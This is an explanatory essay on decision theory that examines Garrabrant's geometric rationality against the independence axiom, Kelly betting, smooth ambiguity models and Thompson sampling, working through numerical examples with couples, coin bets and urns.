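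A couple who saw this coming would choose Boston at the start and keep the penny. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, has a version that works even against agents who know the whole set-up in advance. For Alice and Bob it goes like this:

1. They already hold the policy "California, else Atlanta".
2. Before they hear about the job, a stranger asks for a small fee to go away. If they refuse and no job offer comes, he will let them swap Atlanta for Boston free of charge.
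3. They know that they would accept the swap, because by then California would be impossible and they would prefer Boston. Refusing the fee therefore amounts to choosing "California, else Boston", which scores 35.2.
4. Suppose the fee costs each of them 0.05 units of utility. If they pay, they keep the Atlanta policy with expected utilities of 8.15 and 4.35, and the product is 35.45. They pay.

They could have had the same policy for free by refusing both the fee and the swap. Gustafsson shows that this argument needs fewer assumptions than the money pumps for stronger versions of independence.

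Garrabrant rejects an assumption of both arguments, that the couple will want Boston once they know there is no offer. In his view they are happy to move to Atlanta, because Bob's preferences are satisfied so well in the worlds where he got the job that he can accept a loss in this one. They would pay a penny for Boston if California had never been possible. Because it was possible, they follow the policy they chose beforehand, which makes them updateless, and they refuse both the stranger's fee and the swap.

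Gustafsson rules this out with a principle he calls decision-tree separability, under which whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. He also rejects six ways in which someone might stick to a plan. Some require you to choose against your own preferences at the moment of choice, which he considers irrational. Others change your preferences when you adopt the plan, but then you escape exploitation by giving up the preferences you were trying to defend. You could also have cared about keeping to plans all along, but Gustafsson sees no reason to, since the opportunity you had earlier is a sunk cost and merely having adopted a plan gives you no reason to follow it.

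This last argument is weaker against Alice and Bob than against a single person who merely likes to keep to plans. Their reason for choosing Atlanta is that Alice accepted a policy under which Bob would probably get what he most wanted, and that is still true after the bad news. But someone who accepts Gustafsson's principle will say that it no longer matters, because it concerns a chance that came to nothing.

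The argument resumed on LessWrong in 2026 with *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians tried for two thousand years to prove the postulate from the others, until some of them found consistent geometries without it. The essay starts from Peter Hammond's 1988 result that independence follows from dynamic consistency and consequentialism together. Dynamic consistency means carrying out the plans you make. Consequentialism here means that your choice at each point depends only on what is still possible, which is in effect Gustafsson's principle. An agent that gives up consequentialism but keeps dynamic consistency can therefore violate independence without being exploitable. Edward McClennen worked out this approach in 1990 and called it resolute choice.

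Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that resolute choosers either act against their preferences or change them, as Gustafsson had argued. The reply was that an agent whose preferences always concerned the whole course of events does neither. Thornley also corrected the claim, in the essay's first version, that agents can avoid money pumps simply by predicting their later choices and planning around them. Step 3 above shows why this fails, since Alice and Bob pay the fee because they predict their own choice. Another commenter thought the essay had shown that one can give up consequentialism, but not that one should.

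The essay quotes a 2022 comment in which Garrabrant called the concept of expected utility maximization "a mistake". He wrote that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that you stop caring about possible worlds once you learn that you are not in them. However, an agent can be updateless and still satisfy independence. If Alice and Bob maximized the sum of their utilities, they would choose Boston as the fallback and could follow that policy without ever wanting to depart from it. They violate independence because they average each person's utility over chance and then multiply the results, and being updateless makes this violation safe.

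### A utility that depends on whether the offer came

Perhaps the couple don't violate independence. A commenter on Garrabrant's example proposed treating "Atlanta after no offer" and "Atlanta despite an offer" as different outcomes. The commenter's merged couple use Bob's utilities if the offer comes and Alice's if it doesn't. They go to California in the first case and Atlanta in the second, just as Garrabrant says, while maximizing the expectation of a single utility function. On this view, it is cleaner for agents to care about events in the world than to have preferences that depend on their own probabilities.

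This is a common defence of independence. People have defended the Allais choices by saying that getting nothing after turning down a sure prize is a worse outcome than merely getting nothing. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that if outcomes can include anything, no behaviour could violate the axiom. The proposal for Alice and Bob is less vague because it names the fact that matters, and we can test it by changing the probability while keeping the facts fixed.

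If the chance of an offer is 20 percent instead of 80, Boston becomes the better fallback. With Atlanta as the fallback, Bob expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 and Alice expects 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.6, and the product is 15.68. With Boston, Bob expects 5.2 and Alice expects 4, and the product is 20.8. Only the probability of the offer has changed. But a utility function that gives fixed numbers to "Atlanta after no offer" and "Boston after no offer" ranks them the same way at every probability, so it can't match the couple's choices in both cases.

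If the couple must name one city as the fallback, they switch from Boston to Atlanta when the chance of an offer passes 5/9. If they can also choose the fallback at random, they pick Boston when the chance of an offer is below 1/3, Atlanta when it is above 2/3, and a lottery between the two cities otherwise. When the chance of an offer is 50 percent, for example, their best plan is to choose Atlanta with probability 1/3 if there is no offer.

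To keep the proposal, we would have to make the probability part of the outcome, as in "Atlanta after an 80 percent chance of California". The couple would then care about chances as well as events, which is what the commenter wanted to avoid.

A more modest version works, in which the couple uses the product only once, to set their weights when they make their plan. With an 80 percent chance of an offer, the best policy gives Bob 8.2 and Alice 4.4. If they divide each person's utility by that person's number, Alice counts for about 1.86 times as much as Bob. Atlanta becomes the better city at 1.5, so they can then maximize an ordinary weighted sum and still choose Atlanta if no offer comes. Nobody can exploit them, because they now satisfy independence. With a 20 percent chance, Alice would count for only 1.3 times as much as Bob and they would choose Boston, so their choice depends on which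 probability they used to set the weights.

### Plans that are worse for both

Another argument for settling the matter early doesn't involve an exploiter. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether a good job opens up for Alice or for Bob. If they move for it, the one who gets the job has a utility of 7 and the other has 2. If they stay, each has 4.

If the couple wait for the coin and then multiply, they compare 7 × 2 = 14 with 4 × 4 = 16 and stay, whichever way it landed. Each of them therefore expects 4. If they had planned to move in either case, each would have had an even chance of 7 or 2 and expected 4.5, so waiting leads them to a plan that is worse for both. They would back out of the better plan only because they evaluate the options this way, so we can't defend the method by saying that the better plan was never available.

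If the couple average over people first, they score moving at √14, or 3.74, whichever way the coin lands, and staying at 4. They would therefore turn down the plan even as a single take-it-or-leave-it gamble. If they instead average over chance first and choose the whole policy before the toss, moving scores √(4.5 × 4.5) = 4.5 and staying still scores 4. They move, and both expect to be better off.

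The couple then need to know which moment counts as "before". Garrabrant wants to go back further than when they made a plan. In a variation on his example, Alice and Bob have the job offer and have decided on California when the money for the job disappears overnight. They had never discussed Atlanta and Boston. He suggests that they might still choose Atlanta, because they would have chosen it if they had thought about the possibility in advance.

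But they could have thought about it at many different times. Suppose they put the chance of a job in California at 80 percent last week and would have put it at 20 percent on their wedding day. They should move to Atlanta if they go by last week's estimate and to Boston if they go by the earlier one, and neither date is obviously the right one to use. If each agent goes back to the first decision they ever faced, the problem with the coin can return, because Alice might decide if it lands heads and Bob if it lands tails, when neither has decided anything before. Going back to the beginning of time would give everyone the same starting point, but it isn't clear that Alice and Bob had any expected utility then, since they might never have existed.

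Sticking to the policy can also conflict with the reason for multiplying. Suppose the coin has landed and the job is Alice's. If the couple move, they knowingly take Bob from 4 to 2 in order to take Alice from 4 to 7. In return, Bob has had only a chance at 7, which he lost. If we multiply because the product represents the terms two people would agree on in advance, that chance was fair compensation and Bob has no complaint. If we multiply because it matters more to help whoever is worse off, it is hard to see why Bob should lose out. Averaging over people first would protect him, but it would also make the couple refuse gambles that he and Alice both want to take.

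## A bet on a biased coin

Alice and Bob averaged arithmetically over whether the job offer would come and geometrically over the two of them. For a single person making a bet, Garrabrant averages geometrically over the chance event itself. In his example, you have $100 and know that a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Someone who doesn't know this lets you bet any amount on either side at even odds, so a winning bet earns you as much as you staked.

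If you stake x dollars on heads, you end up with 100 + x if the coin lands heads and 100 − x if it lands tails. The arithmetic expectation of your wealth is

0.6(100 + x) + 0.4(100 − x) = 100 + 0.2x

Each extra dollar adds 20 cents, so E is highest when you stake all $100. The geometric expectation is

(100 + x)^0.6 × (100 − x)^0.4

and its logarithm is 0.6 ln(100 + x) + 0.4 ln(100 − x). An extra dollar raises the first term at the rate 0.6/(100 + x) and lowers the second at the rate 0.4/(100 − x). These rates are equal when 60 − 0.6x = 40 + 0.4x, so x = 20. This is the Kelly bet.

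| Stake on heads | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | E | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $20 | $120 | $80 | $104 | $102.03 |
| $40 | $140 | $60 | $108 | $99.76 |
| $100 | $200 | $0 | $120 | $0 |

Under G, staking twice the Kelly bet is slightly worse than not betting.

### Two selves who own shares of the money

Before the flip, you might turn out to be someone who sees heads or someone who sees tails. Garrabrant treats these two possible selves as stakeholders in your decision, each with a stake equal to its probability. The heads self therefore owns $60 and the tails self $40, and each bets all its money on the outcome it would see. The two bets partly cancel, leaving $20 on heads.

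This divides $200 between the two selves in proportion to their probabilities, with $120 for the heads self and $80 for the tails self, just as Maya and Tom's shares of the cookies matched their weights. Under E, a dollar counts 1.5 times as much when the heads self has it, so the heads self gets all $200. Garrabrant describes this as taking the tails self's money for the greater good.

The analogy with the cookies isn't perfect, because Maya and Tom both exist and only one of your two possible selves ever will. If the coin lands tails, you have nothing and your heads self can't pay you back, though you could say that nobody goes without if it lands heads.

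### Pooling the bettors

Garrabrant adds a friend called Kelly, who also has $100 but thinks the coin has a 90 percent chance of landing tails. She puts $90 on tails and $10 on heads, a net stake of $80 on tails. Another friend, Marge, has $200 and thinks you and Kelly are equally likely to be right. She therefore gives tails a 65 percent chance and puts $130 on tails and $70 on heads, a net stake of $60 on tails. You and Kelly also have $200 between you, and your $20 on heads cancels part of her $80 on tails, so together you make the same net bet as Marge, $60 on tails.

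Your and Kelly's combined stakes still match Marge's after the coin lands heads. You now have $120, Kelly has $20 and Marge has $140. You had given heads six times the probability that Kelly did, so Marge now thinks you are six times as likely as Kelly to be right. She puts the chance of heads at 37/70, or about 53 percent, and stakes $8 on it. You stake $24 on heads and Kelly stakes $16 on tails, which is also a net $8 on heads. You also have six times as much money as Kelly, so the bet between you has changed your shares of the pool exactly as Bayesian updating changed Marge's beliefs about which of you is right.

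If everyone instead bets all their money on the side they think more likely, you put $100 on heads, Kelly puts $100 on tails, and the two bets cancel. Marge, who has $200, puts it all on tails. The total bet therefore depends on whether the $200 belongs to one bettor or two. Garrabrant compares this to majority voting, where a bloc has to be careful whom it admits because a few new members can swing all its votes. Kelly betting is more like proportional representation, and it doesn't matter where you draw the boundaries.

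This result requires a bookmaker who doesn't take a cut. Suppose each dollar you stake wins only 95 cents. If your two selves bet separately, you end up with $117 after heads or $78 after tails, and you have paid the bookmaker's cut on bets that cancel. Garrabrant has the selves bargain over how to divide the money they save by not placing those bets. Each self's utility is proportional to its money, and the zero point for the bargain is having no money. The Nash solution is to stake $17.89 on heads, which leaves you with $117 or $82.11, so the tails self gets the whole saving. But pooling is no longer exact. You and Kelly together now stake a net $61.58 on tails, while Marge stakes $56.32.

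### The argument from long-run growth

The bet is named after a different Kelly. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who gets advance news of results over an unreliable private wire and can still bet at the original odds. If the news is right 60 percent of the time and the odds are even, each bet is like the bet on the coin.

A gambler who stakes everything every time has the highest expected wealth. Starting from $100, the expectation after ten bets is about $619. But this is a 0.6 percent chance of $102,400 and a 99.4 percent chance of nothing. Suppose the gambler instead stakes a fraction f of their wealth each time. After W wins and L losses, they have

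100 × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

Over a long sequence, the share of wins settles at 60 percent, so wealth grows per bet by a factor of (1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4. This factor is the geometric expectation again, and it is highest at f = 0.2, where wealth grows by about 2 percent per bet. Kelly concluded that, with probability one, a gambler who stakes this fraction eventually gets ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stays ahead. He did not settle how the strategy compares with ones that vary over time. He also found that, when the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should ignore the odds and divide all their money among the outcomes in proportion to each outcome's probability, as the selves in Garrabrant's story do.

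The growth argument gives little guidance on a single bet. On one flip, anyone who stakes more than $20 on heads has a 60 percent chance of ending up ahead of you. Kelly accepted that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke and having a fortune. He also described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should maximize the arithmetic expectation each week, since his winnings add up instead of compounding.

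The argument therefore works only if you make many bets and reinvest. Garrabrant's version requires neither, so it covers a single flip, but you have to accept that your possible selves own shares of your money.

### One taste among many

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted that Kelly bettors almost always win in the long run, but he didn't think this was a reason for others to bet the same way. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971), he objected to treating the strategy as a way to maximize expected utility, even approximately. His counterexample was that if utility is proportional to a power of wealth, the Kelly strategy is never the best one, however many bets there are.

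If your utility is the square root of your wealth, the best stake for one flip is $38.46. The square root of a product is the product of the square roots, so over many flips your expected utility is a product with one factor per flip. The best stake is therefore 38.46 percent of your wealth on every flip, however many remain.

Over 100 flips, a Kelly bettor has about an 82 percent chance of ending up richer than you. But your strategy multiplies your expected utility by about 7.1, while the Kelly strategy would multiply it by only 4.4, because when you do end up ahead, you are so much richer. The Kelly bettor's advantage also takes time to show, with only a 62 percent chance of being ahead after ten flips. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* likewise finds that the long run "can be quite long" when the bets are risky.

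*Conditional Rényi Divergences and Horse Betting* arranges these tastes on a scale with a parameter β. When β is 1, the bettor maximizes expected wealth and puts everything on one horse. When β is 0, the bettor maximizes the expected logarithm and bets in proportion to the probabilities. As β falls towards minus infinity, the bettor avoids all risk. The square root corresponds to β = 1/2, and an agent with β = −1 would stake $10.10 on the coin. E and G are two points on this continuous scale, and Samuelson's objection is that the growth argument gives someone with a different β no reason to change it to 0.

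Kelly wrote that his reason for using the logarithm had "nothing to do with the value function" that the gambler attached to money. The essay *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* similarly argues that the strategy is about repeated bets. A commenter replied that such defences assume we care about typical outcomes, which a strict Bayesian would not accept. The typical Kelly bettor does better than the typical square-root bettor, but expected utility also counts the rare cases where the square-root bettor becomes very rich.

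William Ziemba has long taught the Kelly strategy to investors, but in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016), he agrees that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He reports a simulation in which a bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with a 14 percent advantage. The Kelly bettor finished with more than $100,000 in 166 of 1,000 runs, but failed to make a profit in 130 and had $18 left in the worst. A bettor who staked half as much each time failed to make a profit in only 46 runs, but passed $100,000 in just one.

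Garrabrant explains this half-Kelly strategy as a form of pooling. You bet on the coin as if you were two bettors with $50 each. One trusts your estimate of 60 percent and stakes $10, and the other defers to the market's 50 percent and stakes nothing.

Pooling also gives Garrabrant a reason to prefer G to the other points on the scale. Apart from a bettor who never stakes anything, only the Kelly bettor's stakes pool exactly. If you, Kelly and Marge all had square-root utility, you and Kelly would together stake a net $59 on tails, while Marge would stake $110. But someone with one pot of money and a taste for risk might not care whether their bets match a group's.

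### Independence and the logarithm

A Kelly bettor uses only the geometric average, so you can also describe them as an ordinary expected-utility maximizer with logarithmic utility. Garrabrant accepts this, and told a reader that his definition of geometric rationality, which uses both averages, fits Nash bargaining better than Kelly betting.

The Kelly bet therefore satisfies independence, unlike Alice and Bob's choice. Finding it more sensible than staking everything is not evidence against the axiom.

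The selves make a difference only if you choose your stake at random. In Garrabrant's version, each self's utility is linear in money, and you average it arithmetically over any randomness in your own choice before averaging geometrically over the coin. Suppose the bookmaker accepts only bets of exactly $100. Betting scores zero because the tails self gets nothing, and not betting scores 100. If you instead use a random number to bet with probability 0.2, the heads self expects $120 and the tails self $80, which scores 102.03. You would therefore prefer a lottery to both of its outcomes, which violates independence. An expected-utility maximizer with logarithmic utility would refuse the lottery because it carries an 8 percent chance of ending up with nothing.

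If you can stake any amount, you never need to randomize. Staking $20 gives the two selves for certain what randomizing would give them on average, and the two theories agree. With the all-or-nothing bet, they disagree because Garrabrant's version treats the random number differently from the coin. It isn't obvious why a self who sees tails has a claim on your money but a self who has to bet because of the random number does not.

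The same question arises if we compare this case with the couple's. Only chance also separates Bob with the job offer from Bob without it, but Garrabrant treats them as one person whose gains in California can make up for a loss in Atlanta. If the couple treated the two Bobs, and the two Alices, as separate selves, they would average geometrically over the offer as well as over people. They would then choose Boston as the fallback whatever the chance of an offer, and no longer violate independence.

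### Taking the logarithm twice

So far, each self's utility has been proportional to its money. But an extra dollar is usually worth less to someone who is already rich, so your utility might be logarithmic in wealth. If your selves then bargain, you maximize the expected logarithm of the logarithm of wealth.

To avoid negative utilities, Garrabrant uses the logarithm of one dollar plus your wealth. With the coin, you then maximize

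0.6 ln ln(101 + x) + 0.4 ln ln(101 − x)

and stake a little under $17. This number depends on the arbitrary dollar. If you use the logarithm of one plus your wealth in cents instead, you stake a little over $18, because changing the units of money now changes how far your utility is above zero.

Garrabrant first replies that nobody's utility is logarithmic in dollars, because utilities are bounded. He argues that an agent with an unbounded utility function could construct a lottery of infinite value, violating the continuity axiom. The difficulty remains, because a bounded function can follow the logarithm closely over any amount of money a person could have.

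He also points out that the growth argument doesn't support taking a second logarithm. The logarithm in that argument comes from the way wealth compounds, and after enough bets, someone who took it twice would almost certainly wish they had taken it once. But his own argument is meant to apply even to a single bet, and he accepts that it implies taking the logarithm twice. He thinks this might be reasonable but isn't sure he endorses it. It would lose the pooling property, and he doesn't know how to check whether his preferences are really logarithmic in wealth, because he might only think so out of an instinct for Kelly betting.

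This is a problem for anyone using the method, because we usually measure utility by asking which gambles someone would accept, as in the example of the holidays. If you ask a Kelly bettor about bets like the one on the coin, their answers will fit logarithmic utility, even if they value every dollar equally and are cautious only out of fairness to their possible selves. Using that utility function in the bargain would count their caution twice. To avoid this, you would have to measure their utility only with gambles on uncertainties they average arithmetically, so you would already need to know which uncertainties those are.

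## An urn with unknown contents

In the last example you knew the coin's chance of landing heads. When you don't know the chances, there are two uncertainties to average. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn and pays you $100 if it is red and $1 if it isn't. We'll use "chance" for the uncertainty about which ball comes out given the urn's contents, "doubt" for the uncertainty about those contents, and "hypothesis" for each possible mix of balls.

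We can compare three urns. We know that half the balls in the first are red. The second is equally likely to be 25 percent or 75 percent red. The third is equally likely to hold only red balls or no red balls.

| Urn | E throughout | G throughout | E over the draw, then G over the contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half red | 50.5 | 10 | 50.5 |
| 25 or 75 percent red | 50.5 | 10 | 44.0 |
| All red or none | 50.5 | 10 | 10 |

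For the second urn, the bet is worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 1 = 25.75 under one hypothesis and 75.25 under the other, and the geometric mean of these values is 44.0. The overall probability of red is one half in all three urns, so an agent that uses only one kind of average values the three bets equally. An agent that uses E for chance and G for doubt values a bet less when more of its uncertainty is doubt.

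### The smooth ambiguity model

Economists call doubt about probabilities ambiguity, and they have a model with this structure. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, score an act f by

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])]

Here π is one possible set of probabilities for the outcomes, such as the chances of each colour if the urn is 25 percent red, and u is the agent's utility function. The inner average is the act's expected utility if π is correct. The function φ transforms that expected utility, and the outer average weights the results by μ, the agent's probabilities for which π is correct.

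If φ is the logarithm, V(f) is the expected logarithm of the expected utilities, and its exponential is G_μ[E_π[u(f)]]. This expression averages arithmetically over chance, then geometrically over doubt. Garrabrant's arrangement for hypotheses is therefore the smooth ambiguity model with a logarithmic φ.

The working paper behind the article, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), derives φ from an agent's choices. You first observe which lotteries with known odds the agent accepts, which gives a utility function u. You then offer bets on which π is correct, which gives a second utility function, v. For any act, each π has a sure amount that the agent would like as much as the act if it knew that π was correct. You assume that the agent values the act as it would a bet that pays these amounts, depending on which π is correct. The function φ converts u into v. If φ is a straight line, the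 agent treats both kinds of bet alike and maximizes ordinary expected utility. If φ curves downwards, the agent is more cautious about which π is correct than about a lottery. If u equals money and φ is the logarithm, the agent values lotteries at their average payout but treats bets on which π is correct as a Kelly bettor would.

The model does not require φ to be the logarithm. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, mentions a family of functions that economists use in finance, φ(t) = t^(1−α)/(1−α), where a higher α means more aversion to ambiguity. The logarithm is the limiting case at α = 1. For the second urn, the bet is worth 50.5 at α = 0, 44.0 at α = 1 and 38.4 at α = 2. As α grows without limit, the value falls toward the worst case, 25.75, which is also the value in the older maxmin model. Klibanoff and colleagues treat φ as a matter of taste,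 so anyone who insists on G has to explain why everyone should have the same taste.

The comparison also depends on where we set zero. If we add $100 to both payoffs, the third urn is worth √(200 × 101), or $142.1, and the known urn $150.5, so the gap shrinks from $40.5 to $8.4. In the smooth model, a shift in u comes with a matching shift in φ, so the agent's choices stay the same. An agent that always takes the logarithm makes no such adjustment, so it needs to know what counts as zero under each hypothesis.

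### Ellsberg's choices

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment is the usual evidence that people treat doubt and chance differently. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. You choose between a bet on red and a bet on blue, and then between a bet on "red or green" and a bet on "blue or green". Many people choose red in the first case and "blue or green" in the second, picking the bet with known odds both times.

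No single probability for blue fits both choices. Preferring red to blue implies that blue's probability is below a third, and preferring "blue or green" to "red or green" implies that it is above a third. The choices also violate independence, because the two bets in each pair pay the same on green and only that shared payment changes between the pairs.

Now suppose winning pays $100 and losing pays $1, and you think the 60 balls are equally likely to be all blue or all green.

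| Bet | If all blue | If all green | E over both | G over the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Blue | 67 | 1 | 34 | 8.2 |
| Red or green | 34 | 100 | 67 | 58.3 |
| Blue or green | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

An agent that uses G over the hypotheses makes Ellsberg's choices, while one that uses E is indifferent in both cases. But any φ that curves downwards gives the same pattern as long as the agent treats blue and green symmetrically, so Ellsberg's choices support a boundary between chance and doubt, but not G in particular.

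### Epstein's second urn

Epstein's criticism is about where to draw that boundary. He adds a second urn that determines what the first urn holds. The second urn contains three balls, one labelled r and two labelled b or g in unknown proportions. Someone draws one of these balls. If its label is r, the first urn gets one ball of each colour. If it is b, the first urn gets one red and two blue, and if it is g, one red and two green. You can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from the first urn or on the label.

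Epstein thinks that someone who prefers red to blue should also prefer r to b, because the chance of r is a third and the chance of b is unknown. If anything, the preference should be stronger for labels. The chance of b might be zero, but even then the chance of drawing blue is at least 1/9, because r comes up a third of the time and a third of the balls are then blue.

The smooth model can't produce this preference if the hypotheses are the possible contents of the main urn. A bet on a label is then a bet on which hypothesis is true, and the agent has a definite probability for each. If each probability is one third, a bet on r and a bet on b both score 100^(1/3), or about 4.64.

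Epstein makes two further objections. Suppose the second urn has 90 balls, 30 of them r, and you learn that there are at least 20 each of b and g. A bet on blue now seems less ambiguous and should be worth more. But by symmetry each label still has a probability of a third, so the model gives the bet the same value as before. We could reproduce the increase by changing φ, but φ was supposed to describe the bettor's attitude, not the urn. Now suppose you learn instead that the labels are in exactly the proportions you had assumed. Your beliefs haven't changed, so the model still marks down the bet on blue, though you now know all the odds. This treats a two-stage lottery differently from the equivalent one-stage lottery, which Epstein says is arguably a mistake.

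Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein's hypotheses leave out part of what the bettor knows. They put six balls in the second urn, two of them r, and take the possible mixes of labels as the hypotheses. The draw of a label then counts as chance. With equal weight on each mix, the bets have these values:

| Bet | 4 b, 0 g | 3 b, 1 g | 2 b, 2 g | 1 b, 3 g | 0 b, 4 g | G over the mixes |
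|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Blue | 56 | 45 | 34 | 23 | 12 | 29.8 |
| Label r | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Label b | 67 | 50.5 | 34 | 17.5 | 1 | 18.2 |

The agent now prefers red to blue and r to b, and the second preference is stronger, as Epstein wanted. If the agent learns that there is at least one b and one g, the first and last mixes are ruled out and the bet on blue rises to 32.8 without any change in φ. If the agent learns the exact mix, only one hypothesis is left, and the agent treats all remaining uncertainty as chance.

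This answers the objections, but it also shows how much the score depends on the boundary between hypotheses and chance. If the three labels are treated as hypotheses, the bet on blue scores the cube root of 34 × 67 × 1, or 13.2. If the label is treated as chance, the bet scores 29.8, even though the bettor has the same information and the same φ.

Epstein had partly foreseen the reply, arguing that if the modeller may always enlarge the set of states, no behaviour could refute the assumption that people maximize expected utility when they bet on hypotheses. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that they choose the states by a rule from Marschak and Radner's 1972 book on teams, not after seeing the results. The rule requires the states to be detailed enough to represent any information the decision may depend on.

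The two sides also disagree about whether independent uncertainties can offset each other. Suppose two urns are each 25 or 75 percent red, independently. A bet on red from either one is worth 44.0. If you toss a coin to decide which urn to bet on, the expected payoff is 25.75 if both urns are 25 percent red, 50.5 if only one is, and 75.25 if neither is. The geometric average over these cases is 47.1, so the agent prefers the toss to either bet. Epstein thought that someone averse to ambiguity could reasonably be indifferent, since the urns are independent. Klibanoff and colleagues see the toss as ordinary diversification, and they cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji in which aversion to ambiguity was associated with a preference for this kind of mixing. If you knew that the two urns had the same contents, the toss would not help.

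### Hearing part of the result

Like the couple choosing a city, these agents can change their minds as they learn more. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational commits you to behaviour most economists would consider absurd, such as caring about sunk costs or avoiding information. An agent that uses G over hypotheses can behave in both of these ways.

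In another bet on Ellsberg's urn, the 60 balls are again all blue or all green. You name red or blue, and you get $100 if the ball drawn is green or the colour you named, and $1 otherwise. Naming blue is a bet on "blue or green", which is worth 67, and naming red is a bet on "red or green", which is worth 58.3, so you name blue.

Now someone looks at the ball and tells you that it isn't green. That news was certain if the 60 balls are blue and had a one in three chance if they are green, so the probability that they are blue rises to three quarters. Naming red now scores 34^(3/4) × 100^(1/4), or 44.5, and naming blue scores 67^(3/4), or 23.4. If you go by these new scores, you switch to red. If you had expected to hear the news and switch, you would have valued the bet at 58.3 instead of 67, so you would have paid not to hear it.

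If you stick to blue, as Garrabrant has Alice and Bob stick to Atlanta, your choice after the news depends on the prize for a green ball that you know wasn't drawn. If green had paid $1 instead of $100, you would have named red from the start, by 34 to 8.2. An updateless agent avoids the first problem by sticking to its original choice, but is then subject to the complaint about sunk costs. An agent that uses E throughout is indifferent between red and blue before and after the news, whatever green pays.

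Ellsberg's choices can also be explained without changing the theory of choice. According to *The ambiguity aversion literature*, people have learned from real life that whoever offers a bet may be able to manipulate the odds, and they wrongly carry this suspicion into experiments. If so, we can learn little from the choices about how to average. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that the literature on ambiguity aversion hasn't shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational. He proposes that a rational agent aims to make robust choices rather than to avoid ambiguity. On his account, robust choices depend on the context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

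### Counting hypotheses as votes

So far, G has averaged the payoff that each hypothesis predicts. Garrabrant's *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* (2022) instead counts which act is best under each hypothesis. He compares three procedures for an agent that takes an act each day, sees the result, and wants the highest reward that day:

- AIXI, which he names loosely after Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, averages rewards arithmetically over everything and takes the act with the highest average.
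- Plurality gives each hypothesis's probability, as votes, to the act that is best under that hypothesis. The act with the most votes wins.
- Thompson sampling looks at the same votes but lets the agent randomize. It picks the chances of each act that maximize the geometric expectation, over hypotheses, of the chance of taking the act that is best under each.

Suppose there are three hypotheses with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Under the first, act a yields 10 and act b yields nothing. Under the other two, a yields nothing and b yields 5. If the agent takes a with probability p, Thompson sampling maximizes p^0.4 × (1 − p)^0.6, which has the same form as dividing cookies between people with unequal weights. The best p is 0.4, so the agent takes each act with a probability equal to the total probability of the hypotheses under which it is the better act.

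We can now merge the first two hypotheses into one with probability 0.7 and treat the difference between them as chance. Within the merged hypothesis, a pays 10 with probability 4/7 and b pays 5 with probability 3/7. Their expected rewards are 5.7 and 2.1, so all 0.7 of the votes go to a. If we merge all three hypotheses, the expected rewards are 4 and 3, and a gets every vote.

| Hypotheses | AIXI | Plurality | Thompson sampling |
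|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | a | b | a with probability 0.4 |
| First two merged | a | a | a with probability 0.7 |
| All merged | a | a | a |

AIXI gives the same answer in every row because it uses only E. The grouping can change the answers of the other two procedures, but merging the second and third hypotheses would not, because b is the best act under both.

The size of the rewards affects the vote only inside a merged hypothesis. If a paid 3 instead of 10 under the first hypothesis, the separate hypotheses would vote as before, but the first two merged would favour b, and a would get no votes. If a paid a million, the merged hypothesis would favour a as long as the first hypothesis had a probability above about one in 200,000. Garrabrant counts it as an advantage of voting that an unlikely hypothesis can't take over the decision just because its reward is enormous, but merging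 removes that protection within each group.

The agent could also apply G directly to the rewards. With separate hypotheses it would maximize (10p)^0.4 × (5(1 − p))^0.6, and the best p is again 0.4. With the first two merged, the best p is 0.52, compared with 0.7 in the vote, because b still has an expected reward of 2.1 under the merged hypothesis but scores zero there in the vote. Garrabrant prefers votes because the direct method depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If every reward rises by 5, the direct method moves p from 0.4 to 0.5 with separate hypotheses, while the votes stay the same. A probability of taking an act has an obvious zero, which he calls "semi-principled".

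### Wolves and a locked suitcase

Garrabrant argues that separate hypotheses help the agent learn. Suppose one hypothesis is almost true but predicts that taking act a will get the agent eaten by wolves. If this hypothesis has enough probability, AIXI and plurality never take a, so they never find out that there are no wolves.

The standard remedy is for the agent to act at random now and then. If it always does this at a fixed rate, it keeps making mistakes forever. If it does so with probability 1/t on day t, it may still fail to learn. For example, if the hypothesis predicts wolves only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, there is at least about a 29 percent chance that none of the agent's random acts falls on one of those days.

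On those days, Thompson sampling takes act a with a probability equal to the share of votes that a still has, so it eventually tries a and learns the truth. Garrabrant argues that if the true hypothesis starts with positive probability, the chance of taking the truly best act tends to 1. His toy model assumes that you know what you want, get good feedback and can carry on after a mistake. In real life, someone who goes to check for wolves may be killed.

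In *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi also recast the method to explain how it balances exploring with using what the agent already knows. They say this mechanism had remained a mystery.

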